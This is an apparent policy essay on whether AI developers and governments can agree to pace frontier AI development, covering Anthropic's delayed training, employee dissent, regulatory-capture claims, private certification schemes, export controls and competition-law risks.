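Anthropic has carried out more of its plan than governments have. Embedded evaluators have begun work at the company, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued,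 which will recover some of the lost time. But there were no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

### Employees against employers

Axios' Madison Mills reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, but he thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

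People at Anthropic disagree about as widely as the companies do. Anthropic's official position doesn't reveal what its individual employees want, and reports about "many" or "some" employees don't show how large each group is. People who sign letters or talk to reporters may also worry more than their colleagues do.

Employees can influence what developers promise. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. TheZvi likes this approach in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in. This pressure is probably weaker between American and Chinese developers, because fewer people choose between job offers from both.

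### Market position or nationality

A developer's place in the market explains some of these differences. Nvidia earns money when other companies build more AI infrastructure, so a slowdown would reduce its orders. Anthropic and OpenAI face rising training costs, and Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slowing down would help them show investors a path to profit. A rule that keeps companies in their current order would also benefit the leader more than its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for restraint.

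David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competition. He argues that small developers, unlike large laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed costs of audits. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and people are already wary of the industry.

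But market position only partly explains what developers have agreed to. Musk endorsed pacing, at least in his limited sense, even though his company xAI trails the leaders. Mistral signed the EU code that Meta refused to sign, although Mistral is much smaller and, like Meta, has published the weights of many of its models. Mistral is a European company with European customers, which may have influenced its decision.

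Nationality better explains which agreements a developer had the chance to join. The White House gathered American companies. Amodei's second step covers only developers in democratic countries, which would exclude DeepSeek even if it accepted every limit that Anthropic did. In June he had already described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. Differences in political regime therefore limit agreement between developers partly because Anthropic has built those differences into its proposal.

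### Can private bodies cross borders more easily?

The Seoul summit is the best evidence that companies can sometimes agree where governments can't. The Chinese developer Zhipu accepted the company commitments there, but China did not sign the ministers' statement issued the next day. Companies can make commitments without parliamentary ratification. An evaluator such as METR could in principle work for developers in several countries and use the same tests for all of them. Environmental auditors already do something similar under ISO 14001.

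In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a detailed system for one country, in which private bodies would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete, and Ball expects them to adapt to new technology faster than a central regulator. They would oversee whole companies instead of individual models, so oversight would also cover models that a company uses only internally. If several governments recognised the same certifying bodies, developers in those countries could follow the same rules without a new treaty.

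That "if" depends on states. In Ball's scheme, the government authorises the private bodies and grants the legal protection that gives developers a reason to join. Governments can also stop a private arrangement that they dislike:

- **Export controls.** In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments, the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist. American companies now need a licence to send it controlled technology. Showing such technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, so a Chinese evaluator at an American laboratory might need a licence as well.
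- **Security law.** In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to documents and data related to national security. A foreign evaluator with an employee's access to a Chinese laboratory could hardly avoid seeing material that officials might put in that category.
- **Licensing.** China's filing rules for public AI services give officials a way to punish a developer that joins a foreign scheme without permission.

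Zhipu's signature is weak evidence that Chinese developers can act independently, because the Chinese government may have had no reason to object to a promise that required so little.

Competition law limits private agreements even between companies in the same country. In September four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, claiming that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so given paying customers less for their money (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026). The public replies to Amodei's essay seem to be weak evidence of such an agreement, since none of them set a speed or a date. Actually agreeing on either would carry much more legal risk for the companies.

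AI developers' sincere concern for safety may not protect them from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that competition would lead to dangerous work. Specialists in competition law have warned that a joint AI slowdown could raise the same problem, according to *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026), and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly could break the law, and suggests passing it through a third party.

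With careful legal advice, developers can probably share test methods, but a joint limit on training would be much safer for them legally if a government ordered it. An international limit would need legal protection in every jurisdiction whose competition law applied, including the EU. Private governance is therefore most useful for the less demanding parts of an accord, where agreement was already easiest.

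Some critics also object to letting companies set the pace, even if the law allowed it. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all, and the plaintiffs' lawyer objects to leaving safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies. Amodei now takes a similar view on enforcement, writing that only a law can ensure every company complies.

### What an accord with developers would have to settle

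The parties to an agreement that included developers would first have to decide which activity to limit. Musk is willing to hold back releases, Amodei would also restrict how developers use new models internally, and some of Amodei's staff would end training. These positions are all held within American companies, so an agreement between the US and China would not reconcile them. An agreement that limited only releases would win the most support, but it would not cover internal use, which worries Amodei most.

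The parties would also have to decide which companies to cover. Amodei wants rules only for developers at or near the frontier and would let regulators draw the line. Suppose two developers each take six months to build a new model, and one is four months behind. A 90-day wait that applied only to the leader could stretch its cycle to nine months, so it would finish its second new model in month 18, two months after the follower. If the wait applied to both, the follower would finish in month 22 and the leader would stay ahead. In practice the wait would probably add less than 90 days, because developers could keep working with older models. Leaders would still have a reason to refuse a narrow rule, but a broad one would raise Sacks's objection about small companies.

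Both of these disputes are mainly about interests and would exist even if every developer were American. Disagreement over who may inspect a laboratory depends much more on nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to admit outside evaluators, but there may not yet be an evaluator that the US and Chinese governments would both allow into laboratories in both countries. Even if each government insisted on its own evaluators, developers could start now on writing common tests for them to use. Working together on tests would be less risky under competition law than agreeing on how fast to train models.
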